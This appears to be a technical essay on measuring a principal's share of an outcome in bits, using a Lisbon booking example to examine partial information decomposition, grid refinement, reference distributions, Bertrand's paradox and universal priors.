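The two-bit copy is a small version of the Lisbon grid, with two cities and two weeks. The traveller sets one coordinate and the agent sets the other, yet under this definition, neither provides any unique information. On the full grid, the definition would class three bits as redundant and three as synergistic, although this had seemed the easiest case for dividing the credit.

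Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best. Part of the disagreement is over whether "Lisbon in week 3" is a pair of facts or just one of 64 labels. If only the probabilities matter, the label works as well as the pair, and it is less clear that the traveller and the agent supplied different parts of it.

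A better definition cannot satisfy everyone. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) proved that, even with only two sources, no decomposition can have all three of these properties of ordinary mutual information: no part is negative, relabelling the outcomes changes nothing, and one can calculate the information about a composite target by taking its components one at a time. A decomposition can have any two of them.

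Their proof uses the exclusive-or, and the switch example can illustrate it. A booking record might list the traveller's message and the final city. We can then ask how much information the message and the reservation share about that record.

- **Message first.** The reservation gives no information about the message, so they share nothing about it. Once we know the message, it has nothing further to add about the city, so they share nothing there either. The total is zero.
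- **City first.** Neither source alone gives any information about the city, so they share nothing about it. But once we know the city, the reservation reveals whether the traveller said "switch", and so of course does the message. They share one bit.

The record is the same in both cases, so the calculation depends on the order in which someone lists its entries. The decomposition was supposed to remove that dependence. Avoiding it means accepting negative parts or giving up the step-by-step calculation.

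Ay, Polani and Virgo (2019), in *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory*, are less ambitious in that they do not try to measure redundancy. They use a generalised Shapley value to give each source and each combination of sources a share of the information. No share can be negative, however many sources there are. In the overlap case, the traveller gets two bits and the agent one, so the overlap is still divided equally, and that choice needs defending. In the switch example, each party gets zero and the pair gets the whole bit. This describes the case well but does not settle the traveller's share, because the bit belongs to neither party separately.

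## Which outcomes are counted, and how finely

In the original Lisbon booking, the traveller decides the city and the agent decides the week. These choices don't overlap or interact, so each party gets three bits whichever we count first. But the traveller's share is one half only because we chose a grid of outcomes with eight weeks and no hotels.

If we record only the city, there are eight outcomes and the traveller's word picks out one of them, so the share is 3/3, or 1. Adding the weeks brings it back to one half. If we also distinguish 64 equally weighted hotels for each city and week, there are 4,096 outcomes, so the total is 12 bits and the share is a quarter. With 24 more yes-or-no details, such as whether the room has a bath, the total is 36 bits and the share is a twelfth. We can always add more details, so we can make the share as close to zero as we like, even though the traveller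 says the same word and takes the same trip every time.

We can just as easily raise the share by merging all the Lisbon trips into one cell and all the other trips into a second. The cell that occurred is then the whole acceptable set, so the total is three bits and the share is 1. The same method works for any instruction that rules something out. Anyone free to choose the grid can therefore give the traveller any share above zero.

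As outcomes are divided more finely, all the extra bits are attributed to the agent, because the measure credits it with whatever the instruction left open. That seems fair for the choice of week, but less so for the room number, which a receptionist chose, or the weather on arrival, which nobody chose. We could exclude outcomes the agent didn't settle, but the measure would still count the millisecond at which it paid, which few people would call a decision.

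### Two ways to weight a finer grid

Anyone who refines a grid also has to weight the new cells, which was easy when every city had 64 hotels. Suppose instead that Lisbon has 57 hotels and the other seven cities have one each, and that every hotel is available in all eight weeks.

One option is to count every cell equally, since *Measuring Optimization Power* allows plain counting as a measure for a finite space. Lisbon then has 57/64 of the weight, and the instruction "Lisbon" falls from 3 bits to 0.17. The other option is to keep each city's weight at 1/8 and divide it equally among the city's hotels. "Lisbon" then stays at 3 bits, the total rises to about 11.8 bits (3 for the city, 3 for the week and 5.8 for the hotel), and the instruction's share of the total is about 25%.

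If Lisbon has one hotel and the other seven cities have nine each, counting has the opposite effect:

| Hotels | Weights | Specification bits | Total bits | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 in Lisbon, 1 in each other city | Counted equally | 0.17 | 9 | 2% |
| 57 in Lisbon, 1 in each other city | Carried along | 3 | 11.8 | 25% |
| 1 in Lisbon, 9 in each other city | Counted equally | 6 | 9 | 67% |
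| 1 in Lisbon, 9 in each other city | Carried along | 3 | 6 | 50% |

Equal counting can be appropriate. If the agent would otherwise pick a hotel at random from the list of 64, it would end up in Lisbon almost nine times in ten in the first case, and the traveller's word would change very little. But equal counting changes the weights of the cities as well as the level of detail, so changing only the detail requires carrying the weights along.

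The general result for carried weights is simple. When we split a cell, the weights of the pieces add up to the weight of the old cell. An acceptable set made up of whole cells therefore keeps its weight, and its specification bits stay the same. The total can only rise or stay where it was. If c is the old cell that occurred and c′ is the piece of it that occurred, then

$$-\log_2 P(c')=-\log_2 P(c)+\left(-\log_2 P(c'\mid c)\right)$$

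The last term is never negative, and it is zero if we did not split c. Splitting "Athens in week 5" therefore has no effect on the share for a Lisbon trip. But if we describe some cities in more detail than others, instructions naming those cities will seem to fix a smaller share of the trip. With carried weights and 57 hotels in Lisbon, the instruction "Lisbon" fixes 25% of a trip there, while "Athens" fixes 50% of a trip to Athens.

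### The limit of finer and finer grids

The numerator of the averaged share, U, is the mutual information between the instruction and the outcome, which can rise when we refine the grid. Suppose the traveller asks for either an odd-numbered or an even-numbered room, with equal probability. A grid of cities and weeks gives no information about which they asked for, and neither does adding hotels. Adding room numbers gives the full bit. Mutual information can therefore stay the same through several refinements and then jump.

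Dividing outcomes more finely never reduces the information they give about the instruction, because merging outcomes never increases it (the data-processing inequality). *Information-Distilling Quantizers* (2018) applies this inequality to a variable coarsened into M cells, and adds that M cells can give at most log₂ M bits. A grid with eight cells therefore gives at most three bits about anything.

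The instruction also limits the numerator, because an outcome cannot give more information about the instruction than the instruction contains. If the traveller is equally likely to name any of eight cities, the numerator cannot exceed three bits, however fine the grid.

Mathematicians use this behaviour to define mutual information for continuous quantities as the supremum, or least upper bound, of its values on all finite partitions. According to *Entropy and dimension of disintegrations of stationary measures* (2019), Dobrushin showed in 1959 that any sequence of partitions gives the same supremum if together they generate all the sets to which we can assign probabilities. So two people who start from different grids and keep refining them will converge on the same numerator. Austin (2018), in *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures*, extends two generalisations of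 mutual information to continuous variables in the same way. Both can cover three or more variables, such as two travellers and a booking, and neither can rise when we coarsen the variables.

The denominator of U is the entropy of the outcome, which grows without limit as a continuous outcome is recorded more finely. Suppose the traveller is equally likely to ask for an arrival in any of the four six-hour blocks of the day, and the actual arrival time is spread evenly over the chosen block. The instruction gives two bits of information about the arrival time, whether we record it to the hour or more finely. The entropy is about 4.6 bits if we record the arrival to the hour, 10.5 to the minute, 16.4 to the second and 26.4 to the millisecond. The traveller's share therefore falls from 44% to 19%, 12% and 8%, and finer recording would lower it further.

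A derivation in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) shows why mutual information and entropy behave differently. The derivation divides each continuous variable into bins of width ε, so the probability of a bin is roughly ε times the density there. Mutual information uses the ratio of the probability of a pair of bins to the product of their separate probabilities. Both contain ε², which cancels. Entropy uses the logarithm of a single probability, so ε does not cancel, and each halving of the bin width adds about one bit to the entropy.

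Dividing by differential entropy, a finite quantity that replaces the probabilities in the entropy formula with densities, does not solve the problem, because differential entropy depends on the unit of measurement. For the arrival time it is about 4.6 bits in hours, zero in days and −2.8 bits in weeks. The traveller's share would be 44% in hours and −71% in weeks, and in days we would have to divide by zero.

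The share does not always fall to zero under refinement. Suppose a client tells a furniture mover exactly where to put the centre of a table but leaves the angle open. If we divide each of the two position coordinates and the angle into 2ᵏ equal parts, the instruction has 2k of the total 3k bits, so the client's share is 2/3 on every such grid. The instruction gains bits as the grid gets finer because the set of placements it allows shrinks with the cells.

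But real clients don't mean a position exactly. Suppose the room is a square 10.24 metres wide and the client accepts any position in a particular one-centimetre square. Each coordinate then contributes ten bits, so the instruction fixes 20 bits, however small we make the cells. If the angle, which the client leaves open, adds ten bits, the client's share is 20/30. If we halve the cell width for both coordinates and the angle ten more times, the total rises to 60 bits and the share falls to a third. With further halving, the share approaches zero.

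### Text and its natural grain

Text seems to avoid this difficulty because it comes in discrete pieces. The measure of human contribution that Xie and colleagues propose uses tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model produces one at a time, so nobody has to decide how finely to describe a sentence. The length of the text still matters, however. When they gave Llama-3 identical titles and asked for outputs of different lengths, the measured human share was lower for longer outputs.

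They had expected this, and it seems right. A model that writes 500 words from a title has added more than a model that writes 100. In the Lisbon example, by contrast, the trip already included a hotel before we added hotels to the grid, so the finer grid only describes the same result differently. A good measure would change when the article gets longer, because the result is different, but not when the grid gets finer. The share changes in the same way in both cases.

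The effect of length also makes scores hard to compare across kinds of writing. In Xie and colleagues' dataset, the summaries used as prompts averaged 78 words for news articles and 68 for paper abstracts, while the original texts averaged 533 and 134. They found that the same type of prompt gave different scores in different fields, which they attribute to such differences in content. They also warn that the method may not apply directly to images, audio or video, where the data may not be discrete. Scanning a drawing at twice the resolution quadruples the number of pixels to account for, even though the drawing is the same.

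### Adding outcomes

Refinement splits outcomes that are already on the grid, but we can also add outcomes that were missing. If all N outcomes have equal weight and n of them are acceptable, then

$$\text{share fixed}=1-\frac{\log_2 n}{\log_2 N}$$

For the original booking, the instruction's share of the bits is 1 − 3/6, or one half. If the agent can also book eight more cities, this adds 64 trips that "Lisbon" rules out. The acceptable set is then 8 trips out of 128, so the instruction supplies four bits out of seven, and its share rises to 4/7. If the 64 new trips instead all go to Lisbon, perhaps on ships with 64 sailing dates, the acceptable set is 72 trips out of 128. The instruction then supplies only 0.83 bits out of seven, and its share falls to about 12%. The share changes even though the traveller says "Lisbon" and flies there in week 3 in both cases.

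We can't avoid this by keeping the old weights, because any weight we give to the new outcomes has to come from the old ones. A small weight limits the effect. If the eight new cities get 1% between them, taken evenly from the old trips, the share rises only from 50% to about 50.1%. But we can't safely give them zero weight, because if the agent then booked one of the new trips, its total bits would be infinite.

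What to add matters most when the agent's abilities are growing. A natural choice of outcome space is everything the agent could bring about. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) discusses a measure of this called empowerment, the greatest mutual information that an agent's actions can have with the outcome. If the actions fully determine the outcome, empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach. An agent that can book any of 64 trips has six bits of empowerment. If the trips are weighted equally, the total for a single booking is also six bits. Both increase by one bit each time the number of reachable trips doubles.

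New abilities usually open up both permitted and forbidden outcomes. If the number of trips doubles from 64 to 128 and an eighth of the new trips are acceptable, as an eighth of the old ones were, "Lisbon" still supplies three bits but the total rises from six to seven. The traveller's share falls from one half to 43%. To keep it at one half, the number of acceptable trips must equal the square root of the total number. With 256 trips, only 16 can be acceptable. Eight of the original 64 already are, so at most eight of the 192 new trips can go to Lisbon. If a principal keeps giving the same instruction, its share will therefore fall unless the instruction rules out a larger fraction of the new options than of the old ones.

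This fits a common worry about capable machines. As the AI learns to do more, the total number of bits grows, but the instruction that a coin must not come up heads still contributes only about one. The principal's share therefore falls towards zero, even if the instruction was adequate for a weaker machine.

The rise to 4/7 is harder to make sense of. The traveller hasn't gained any say over the trip to Lisbon just because the agent can now book Osaka. Saying "Lisbon" does now rule out 64 more things that the agent could really have done, but the traveller may never have heard of those options, and the agent still chooses the week.

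The size of a change in the share is also a poor guide to how much the change matters. Csaky points out that an agent can have high empowerment over something irrelevant, as when a robot controls a light switch but knows nothing about the hidden state of a latch. If a booking agent learns to switch ten lamps in the hotel room on or off, the total rises from 6 bits to 16 and the traveller's share falls to 19%. Learning to take out a loan in the traveller's name would matter more, but may add only one bit.

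Alternatively, the outcome space could include everything physically possible, whether or not the agent can bring it about. The share would then stay constant as the agent's abilities grew. But the total would be so large that nearly every ordinary instruction would have a share close to zero, and the share would be the same for an agent that can only book flights as for one that can do far more.

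### Outcomes that share a value

Marklund and colleagues also have to choose how finely to distinguish outcomes when they calculate how much information a designer must convey about what the designer wants. Their first theorem gives a minimum, assuming that every outcome has its own independent reward. Their second theorem groups outcomes into the cells of a known partition. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent and identically distributed. If the rooms of each hotel form a cell, an agent that learns one room is good knows that the hotel's other rooms are equally good, but it learns nothing about other hotels.

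The new minimum differs from the old one only in its attainability factor, which is now the highest expected attainability of any cell instead of any outcome. A cell's attainability is the probability that the agent would land somewhere in the cell if it tried as hard as possible. A cell is at least as attainable as any outcome in it, so grouping outcomes can lower the minimum but not raise it.

In the earlier example, the best outcome had an attainability of 1 in 1,000 and the minimum was about 2,300 bits. Suppose we group the outcomes into cells of 100, and each outcome in a cell is available in a different thousandth of the possible environments. The agent can then reach the cell in a tenth of environments, and the minimum drops to about 23 bits.

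Suppose instead that a single obstacle blocks the whole cell. If the airport is closed in 999 environments out of 1,000, the agent can reach either all 100 rooms or none, so the cell is no more attainable than one room and the minimum stays at 2,300 bits. Marklund and colleagues show that this holds whenever each policy leads to one definite outcome and, in any given environment, all the outcomes in a cell are equally attainable.

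Equal attainability isn't enough without the first condition. A pilot can usually choose the hour of landing but not the exact second. Even if every second in that hour is equally attainable, the hour is far more attainable than any single second, because its probability under one flight plan is the sum of the probabilities of all 3,600 seconds.

Marklund and colleagues find it natural to expect similar outcomes to be about equally attainable, and they conclude that this kind of generalisation is unlikely to help the designer of a coding agent much. The conclusion depends on why outcomes are unattainable. If two equally good programs rely on different software libraries, one may work where the other fails, and grouping them does help. The assumption of definite outcomes is also demanding, because an outcome in their example includes users' future prompts, so the agent would need to know exactly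 which prompts would follow from each policy.

A pessimist can't use the theorem to raise the minimum again by splitting the cells. If we split each hotel room by the colour of its towels, each piece is less attainable than the whole, but the pieces have the same reward. Their rewards are therefore not independent, and the theorem doesn't apply to the finer partition. Merging cells doesn't work either, because the outcomes in a merged cell could have different rewards. Unless the rewards are known in advance, at most one partition can satisfy both assumptions.

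The information the designer has to convey doesn't grow with irrelevant detail either. In proving the theorem, Marklund and colleagues show that a proxy that is constant within cells carries the same information whether we list rewards by outcome or by cell. Once the agent knows that towel colour makes no difference, splitting rooms by towel colour gives it nothing more to learn. The traveller's share, however, can change with irrelevant detail, because the total bits include every distinction on the grid, whether or not anyone values it.

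However, the theorem assumes a partition of outcomes into cells, each containing outcomes the designer values equally. Marklund and colleagues think real cases are unlikely to fit this exactly, and treat the cells as approximations to clusters of similar outcomes. Someone still has to decide how similar two outcomes must be to share a cell.

### Stopping at the relevant grain

An obvious reply is that we should distinguish outcomes only as finely as the task requires. For a holiday booking, that means ignoring differences in milliseconds or towels. This would give a finite total and a sensible share.

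Csaky defines such a grain by starting with a list of questions about the world, called targets, and putting two states of the world in the same cell if every question has the same answer in both. The questions "Which city?" and "Which week?" give the 64 cells of the original grid. This definition is meant to spare an agent from having to find out every microscopic or private fact when its task needs only a few.

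This works well once someone has chosen the questions. A traveller who only wants to see Lisbon may ask just "Which city?", which gives a share of 1. An agency that earns commission on hotels would ask about the city, the week and the hotel, which gives a share of a quarter if every city has 64 hotels. Both have applied the definition correctly. The principal's preferences could also determine the questions, but that requires knowing what the principal cares about.

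If we count only what the instruction mentions, every instruction that the agent obeys fixes the whole result, because we ignore everything it left open. The traveller mentioned only a city, so only the city would count, and the traveller's share would be 1. A statistical version of this rule has the same problem. *Information-Distilling Quantizers* describes how to merge values of one variable without losing information about another, by combining all the values that imply the same probabilities for the other variable. If we do this to the trips, all eight weeks in Lisbon merge into one cell, because they are equally strong evidence that the traveller said "Lisbon". The same happens to the other cities, so the traveller's share is again 1.

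We could instead count the outcomes that people in the travel business normally treat as relevant. Most would probably include the hotel but not the room number. But suppose a pipe bursts above the bed in room 12, and the traveller and the agency argue about who was responsible for choosing that room. If the room number now counts, the traveller's share of the booking has fallen since the trip began, although the booking hasn't changed. If we count only what seemed relevant when the agent booked, the share stays the same, but it leaves out the choice they are arguing about.

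## Which reference distribution to use

After the traveller and the agency agree on a grid, they still have to decide how much weight to give each outcome. The Lisbon grid has equal weights for convenience, but for many results there is more than one way to make the weights equal.

Suppose a client tells a workshop, "Make a cubic box with an edge of at most 1 metre", and the workshop can make boxes with edges of up to 2 metres. If we spread the weight evenly over edge lengths, the acceptable boxes get half of it, and the instruction has one bit. An edge of at most 1 metre also means a face of at most 1 square metre, out of a possible 4, so spreading the weight evenly over areas gives the same boxes a quarter of it, and the instruction has two bits. It also means a volume of at most 1 cubic metre, out of a possible 8, so spreading the weight evenly over volumes gives the same boxes an eighth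 of it, and the instruction has three bits.

The example adapts the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's puzzle about a factory that makes cubes of unknown size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* uses the puzzle to show the limits of the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probabilities if we have no reason to favour any of them. We could equally well use the fourth or fifth power of the edge. If we spread the weight evenly over the k-th power of the edge, the instruction has k bits, and since k need not be a whole number, we can get any positive number of bits. In *Simplicity and indifference*, Schwarz describes the principle as giving equal probability to possibilities that are similar in a certain respect, and notes that the tricky part is explaining which respect counts.

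The client's share of the result changes too. To get a finite total, let us divide the edges into four half-metre ranges and say that the workshop makes a box with an edge between 0.5 and 1 metre. The grid is the same in every row of this table:

| Weight spread evenly over | Specification bits | Total bits | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Face area | 2 | 2.42 | 83% |
| Volume | 3 | 3.19 | 94% |

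If the workshop had made a box with an edge under half a metre, the share would have been 50% in every row. The total would have been two, four or six bits, growing in proportion to the specification bits.

### What relative entropy fixes

Differential entropy gave different answers for an arrival time in hours and in days. It also gives different answers for the edge and volume of the boxes, even if we keep the same weights. If we spread the weight evenly over edges, the differential entropy before the instruction is 1 bit for the edge and about 1.7 bits for the volume. After the instruction, it is 0 bits for the edge and about −1.3 bits for the volume. The instruction therefore reduces the entropy by one bit if we use the edge and by three bits if we use the volume.

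Relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, avoids this problem. It compares two distributions through the ratio of their densities:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\int q(x)\log_2\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx$$

Let P be the reference distribution, with density p, and let Q be P restricted to the acceptable set A and renormalized, with density q. The relative entropy of Q with respect to P is the integral of q log₂(q/p). Inside A, the ratio q/p is always 1/P(A), so the integral equals −log₂ P(A), which is the number of specification bits. Describing the boxes by volume instead of edge length multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. If P is uniform over edge lengths, the instruction therefore has one bit under either description.

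However, we have to choose P before we can use the formula. If P is uniform over volumes, the same calculation gives three bits, however we describe the boxes. Once we have chosen P, relative entropy doesn't depend on the coordinates, but it provides no way to choose P.

### Bertrand's chord

Van Fraassen's factory descends from a problem that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand posed in the 1880s. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the sides of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/2 if we spread the probability evenly over the chord's distance from the centre, 1/3 if we spread it over the angle at which the chord meets the circle, and 1/4 if we spread it over the positions of the chord's midpoint inside the circle. The instruction "Draw a chord longer than the triangle's side" therefore has 1, 1.58 or 2 bits, depending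 on which distribution we use.

Stating the principle of indifference more carefully doesn't remove the ambiguity. *The Principles of Probability* (Swanson, 2025) gives the principle an exact meaning in a formal logic, and proves that for Bertrand's chord it requires only that the distribution stay the same when we rotate the circle. Every probability from 0 to 1 is consistent with this, so the instruction can have any number of bits from zero upwards.

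Swanson also shows that defining a new quantity can change what the principle requires. If all we know about a number is that it lies between 0 and 1, his version of the principle does not constrain its distribution. But if we define a second number as one minus the first, the principle requires the distribution to be symmetric about the middle. If we instead define the second number by swapping the bottom third of the range with the rest, the principle requires the bottom third to have a probability of one half. The instruction "Set the dial to a third or less" would then have exactly one bit, because someone had defined a second number that the agent never uses. Swanson's explanation is that we can no longer tell which of the two numbers was the original, so the problem has changed. That seems right, but it makes the weights depend on which quantities someone has defined.

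### Any share on a fixed grid

The choice of reference distribution can move the share just as freely on a finite grid as with continuous quantities. If the agent follows the instruction, the acceptable set A contains at least one outcome besides the one that occurred, and the instruction rules out at least one outcome, then for any share strictly between 0 and 1, some reference distribution gives the principal exactly that share.

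To construct one, choose any number e between 0 and 1. Give the outcome that occurred, c, a weight of e, and give the whole acceptable set a weight of eˢ. Since s is less than 1, eˢ is larger than e, so some weight is left for the other acceptable outcomes. Since s is more than 0, eˢ is less than 1, so some is left for the outcomes that the instruction rules out. We can divide each remainder however we like, with every outcome getting a positive weight. Then

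$$\text{share fixed}=\frac{-\log_2 e^{s}}{-\log_2 e}=\frac{s\,(-\log_2 e)}{-\log_2 e}=s$$

On the Lisbon grid, we can even keep the weight of Lisbon in week 3 at 1/64, so that the total is always six bits. To give the traveller 90% of the six bits, we give the other seven Lisbon trips about 0.8% of the weight between them and the 56 trips elsewhere about 97.6%. To give the traveller 10%, we give the other Lisbon trips about 64% of the weight and the trips elsewhere about 34%. The word, the grid and the booking are the same in both cases.

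The traveller's share can be exactly 0 or 1 only if the reference distribution gives some trips zero weight. It is 0 if every trip outside Lisbon has zero weight, and 1 if every trip to Lisbon except the chosen one has zero weight.

So the share has no definite value unless there is a reason to prefer one distribution to the others.

### Equal weights and symmetry

The usual defence of equal weights is that with any others we would be claiming knowledge we don't have. If someone hides a prize behind one of three doors and we know nothing more, it would be odd to give one door a probability of more than a third. Physicists guided by this principle have also made correct predictions, including of the viscosity of gases, as Edwin Jaynes pointed out in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973).

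But the electrical engineer Terrence Fine pointed out in 1973 that if we are ignorant about some alternatives, we are equally ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions, and equal weights on those give different answers. Suppose an agency has two travellers and two cities, and the instruction is "Send them both to the same city." If we count who goes where, two of the four arrangements are acceptable, which is one bit. If we count only how many travellers go to each city, two of the three arrangements are acceptable, which is about 0.58 bits.

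Physicists face the same choice when they count the ways that particles can occupy states. Photons follow the second kind of count, and electrons follow a third, in which no two can share a state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no known particles follow the first. Physicists could not have worked out which count applies by reasoning only from their own ignorance.

Jaynes thought we could often single out a distribution by looking at what a problem leaves unstated. Bertrand did not specify the size of the circle, its position or the direction from which we look at it. Jaynes argued that if the question has a definite answer, the answer can't depend on any of these. He showed that independence of direction and size leaves a family of distributions with one free number, q, and excludes the even spread over angles that gave 1/3. In this family, the probability of a long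 chord is (1/2)^q, so the instruction to draw one has q bits. Independence of position then requires q to be 1, which gives a probability of 1/2 and an instruction of one bit.

Jaynes also tested the result. He and a colleague stood over a 5-inch circle on the floor and threw broom straws at it, and the chord lengths from 128 successful throws fitted his distribution closely. He thought this was no accident, because a person who threw straws with any other distribution would have to produce different patterns on circles in slightly different places. Someone who can't be sure of hitting the circle doesn't have enough skill to do that.

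The same kind of argument looks promising for the boxes. If the weights must not depend on the unit of length, every doubling of the edge should get the same weight. Measuring by edge, area or volume then gives the same result, because one doubling of the edge is two doublings of the area and three of the volume. But there are infinitely many doublings below 1 metre, so we have to choose a smallest box. If its edge is an eighth of a metre, there are four doublings up to 2 metres and three of them are acceptable, which gives the instruction about 0.42 bits. If its edge is 1/1024 of a metre, about a millimetre, ten of the 11 doublings are acceptable and the instruction has about 0.14 bits. The client's contribution therefore depends on the smallest box the workshop could make, although the client was worried only about large ones.

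Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, showed more generally that the same three symmetries can give each of Bertrand's three answers, because what they require depends on how someone selects the chord. Jaynes compared two circles of different sizes with the same centre, since a single straw can cross both. Drory instead stood a pointed stick on the edge of a circle and let it fall. The stick can mark a chord in two circles only if they touch at the point where it stands, so the answer has to be independent of size and position for circles that touch there. These conditions give 1/3. When Drory dropped the stick 700 times, it fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords were longer than the side of the triangle, a proportion of 0.339.

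In *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, Shackel describes two strategies for resolving the paradox. One separates the question into several clear questions, and the other tries to show that it was a single clear question all along. Drory's result counts against using symmetry for the second strategy, but he still thinks Jaynes's method is useful for working out the distribution once we know the procedure.

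Symmetry would give equal weights on the Lisbon grid if the cities were interchangeable, but a travel agent does not treat Lisbon and Osaka that way. If the weights depend on a procedure, we need to know how the agent chooses trips when nobody names a city.

### What would have happened otherwise

This suggests using the agent's own behaviour as the reference distribution, much as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution for optimisers. For an instruction, the obvious default is what the agent would have booked if the traveller had asked for a trip without naming a city.

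If the agent would have chosen Lisbon half the time, and the week at random, "Lisbon" has one bit out of four, so the traveller's share is a quarter. If the agent would have chosen Lisbon only one time in 64, "Lisbon" has six bits out of nine, and the share is two thirds. This makes sense, because naming a city the agent would probably have picked anyway makes less difference than naming one it hardly ever picks. With a software agent, we could estimate the default by running the agent many times without naming a city.

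However, the result depends on what we imagine removing. If the traveller had said nothing, the agent would have booked nothing, so Lisbon would have zero weight by default and the instruction would count for infinitely many bits. If there had been no agent, the traveller might have booked the trip themselves. If they would have chosen Lisbon 15 times in 16 and the week at random, their strong preference for Lisbon reduces their share to 0.09 of 3.09 bits, or about 3%.

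If the default is based on the agent's habits, the measure also doesn't count those habits as part of the agent's contribution. Suppose the agent always books week 3 but has no favourite city. Specifying "Lisbon" then takes three bits, and so does specifying the whole trip, so the traveller's share is 1 even though the agent chose the week. If the agent had picked the week by rolling an eight-sided die, it would have added three bits. The more settled the agent's preferences are, the less of the result the measure attributes to it. The uncertainty coefficient has the same weakness.

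The comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* discuss the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The default probability of a taco should therefore be lower in the desert, but it isn't clear how to find that probability. One commenter thought that finding the default distribution was "the entire problem", because the difficulty of the task was what we were trying to measure.

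It also matters whose default is used. If probabilities express someone's uncertainty, a set of outcomes is small only relative to that person's model of the world. The outcome space also depends on that model, since only one course of events will actually happen and the others are possible only as far as the person knows. Someone who knows that a capable agent is trying to reach Lisbon will expect it to succeed, so for that person the set of Lisbon trips isn't small.

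One option is to use the probability that Lisbon would have had without the agent. This works well if the person is unsure whether an agent is at work. For example, a traveller who doesn't know whether the agency is open can ask what would probably happen if it were closed. The method is less clear when the agent's presence is certain. We then have to set aside our beliefs about the agent's competence while keeping all our others, which requires already knowing which parts of the world count as the agent.

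Another reply is to use the entropy of the final result instead of the size of the target, since a stronger optimiser leaves us less to learn from seeing what happened. For continuous outcomes, we would still have to choose coordinates for differential entropy or a reference distribution for relative entropy, as with the boxes.

### Weights from program length

Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested using Kolmogorov complexity to define a measure that might not depend on anyone's beliefs. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of it. The commenter argued that an ice cube has a lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, and that this is a fact about the ice, not about our knowledge of it. We could therefore give each outcome a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its complexity in bits,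 so that each additional bit halves the weight. A universal prior is based on this idea and gives some weight to every possibility that a computer can describe.

Program length depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. But an invariance theorem limits the difference. A program for one machine can run on another if we put a translator of fixed length in front of it, so changing the machine changes the complexity of every string by at most the same constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains why this is good enough for prediction. Someone who uses a universal prior to predict a sequence that a program can generate makes only a limited number of mistakes, and changing the machine adds at most a constant to that limit, which hardly matters over a long enough sequence.

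The constant matters much more for a share. Suppose changing the machine can add or remove up to 100 bits. If an instruction fixes 500,000 bits out of a million, its share changes by well under a tenth of a percentage point. But the Lisbon booking has only six bits, so the same change could give almost any share.

The constant also has no upper limit if we can choose the machine after seeing the booking. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed this for Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence, which adds up the reward an agent can expect in each computable environment, weighted by a universal prior. Legg and Hutter had suggested simply picking a machine, though they warned that the choice could affect how agents compare. Hibbard designed a machine that produces one chosen environment when it reads the one-digit program "1"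 and runs ordinary programs only after a long string of zeros. The chosen environment gets a weight of 1/2, and all the others together get as little as we like.

We could do the same for trips by giving Lisbon in week 3 the program "1". If we count every program that produces a trip, not just the shortest, we can also assign short programs so that the trips' weights come as close as we like to those in the any-share proof. A universal prior on its own therefore doesn't rule out any share between 0 and 1.

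Hibbard also tried giving equal weights to finite-state machines. If no environment ever returns to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score, because the past gives no information about the future. His preferred solution was to write the environments in an ordinary programming language with arithmetic, since numbers describe much of the physical world. This is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of the world that a universal prior was supposed not to need.

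Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions to maximise its expected reward under a universal prior. They constructed a "dogmatic" prior, which makes it very likely that any departure from a chosen policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so, and never learns that departing from it wouldn't have this effect. They also showed that, for some choice of machine, an agent that does nothing gets almost the maximum intelligence score.

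Excluding such contrived machines would require a definition of a natural one. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but they know of no successful definition. In 2010, Markus Müller tried weighting machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that no stable weights of this kind exist. One could instead require a short translator between the chosen machine and some reference machine, but then someone has to choose the reference machine. A short translator might not be enough anyway. If the reward threshold is one in a thousand, running ordinary programs on the machine with the dogmatic prior takes at most ten extra bits, and ten bits is tiny for a computer but more than the total for the Lisbon booking.

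According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), compression and prediction work for any choice of machine, but no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives the choice of prior as a reason why AIXI may never learn to act optimally, and notes that adding exploration can help. An agent that explores can collect evidence against a bad prior. Exploration can't correct the reference weights for the traveller's share, because they are not a prediction that later bookings could prove wrong.

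### Someone's credences

If no distribution is privileged, we could use an actual person's credences, which are the probabilities that person gives to the outcomes. Bits then have a clear meaning, since they measure how much the instruction and the booking would surprise that person. Unlike equal weights, credences also reflect what the person knows about cities, seasons and travel agents.

The traveller and the agent can get opposite answers for the traveller's share, because each can predict its own choice but not the other's. Before saying anything, the traveller is certain of choosing Lisbon but has no idea which week the agent will pick. By the traveller's credences, "Lisbon" has zero bits and the trip has three, so the traveller's share is 0. The agent already knows that it will book week 3 but has no idea which city the traveller will name. By the agent's credences, "Lisbon" and the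 trip each have three bits, so the traveller's share is 1.

An observer who thinks that all 64 trips are equally likely would give the traveller a share of one half. One who has heard that this traveller goes to Lisbon nearly every year will give the traveller a smaller share. One who has already seen the booking confirmation gives the booked trip a probability of 1, so both numbers used to calculate the share are zero and the share is undefined.

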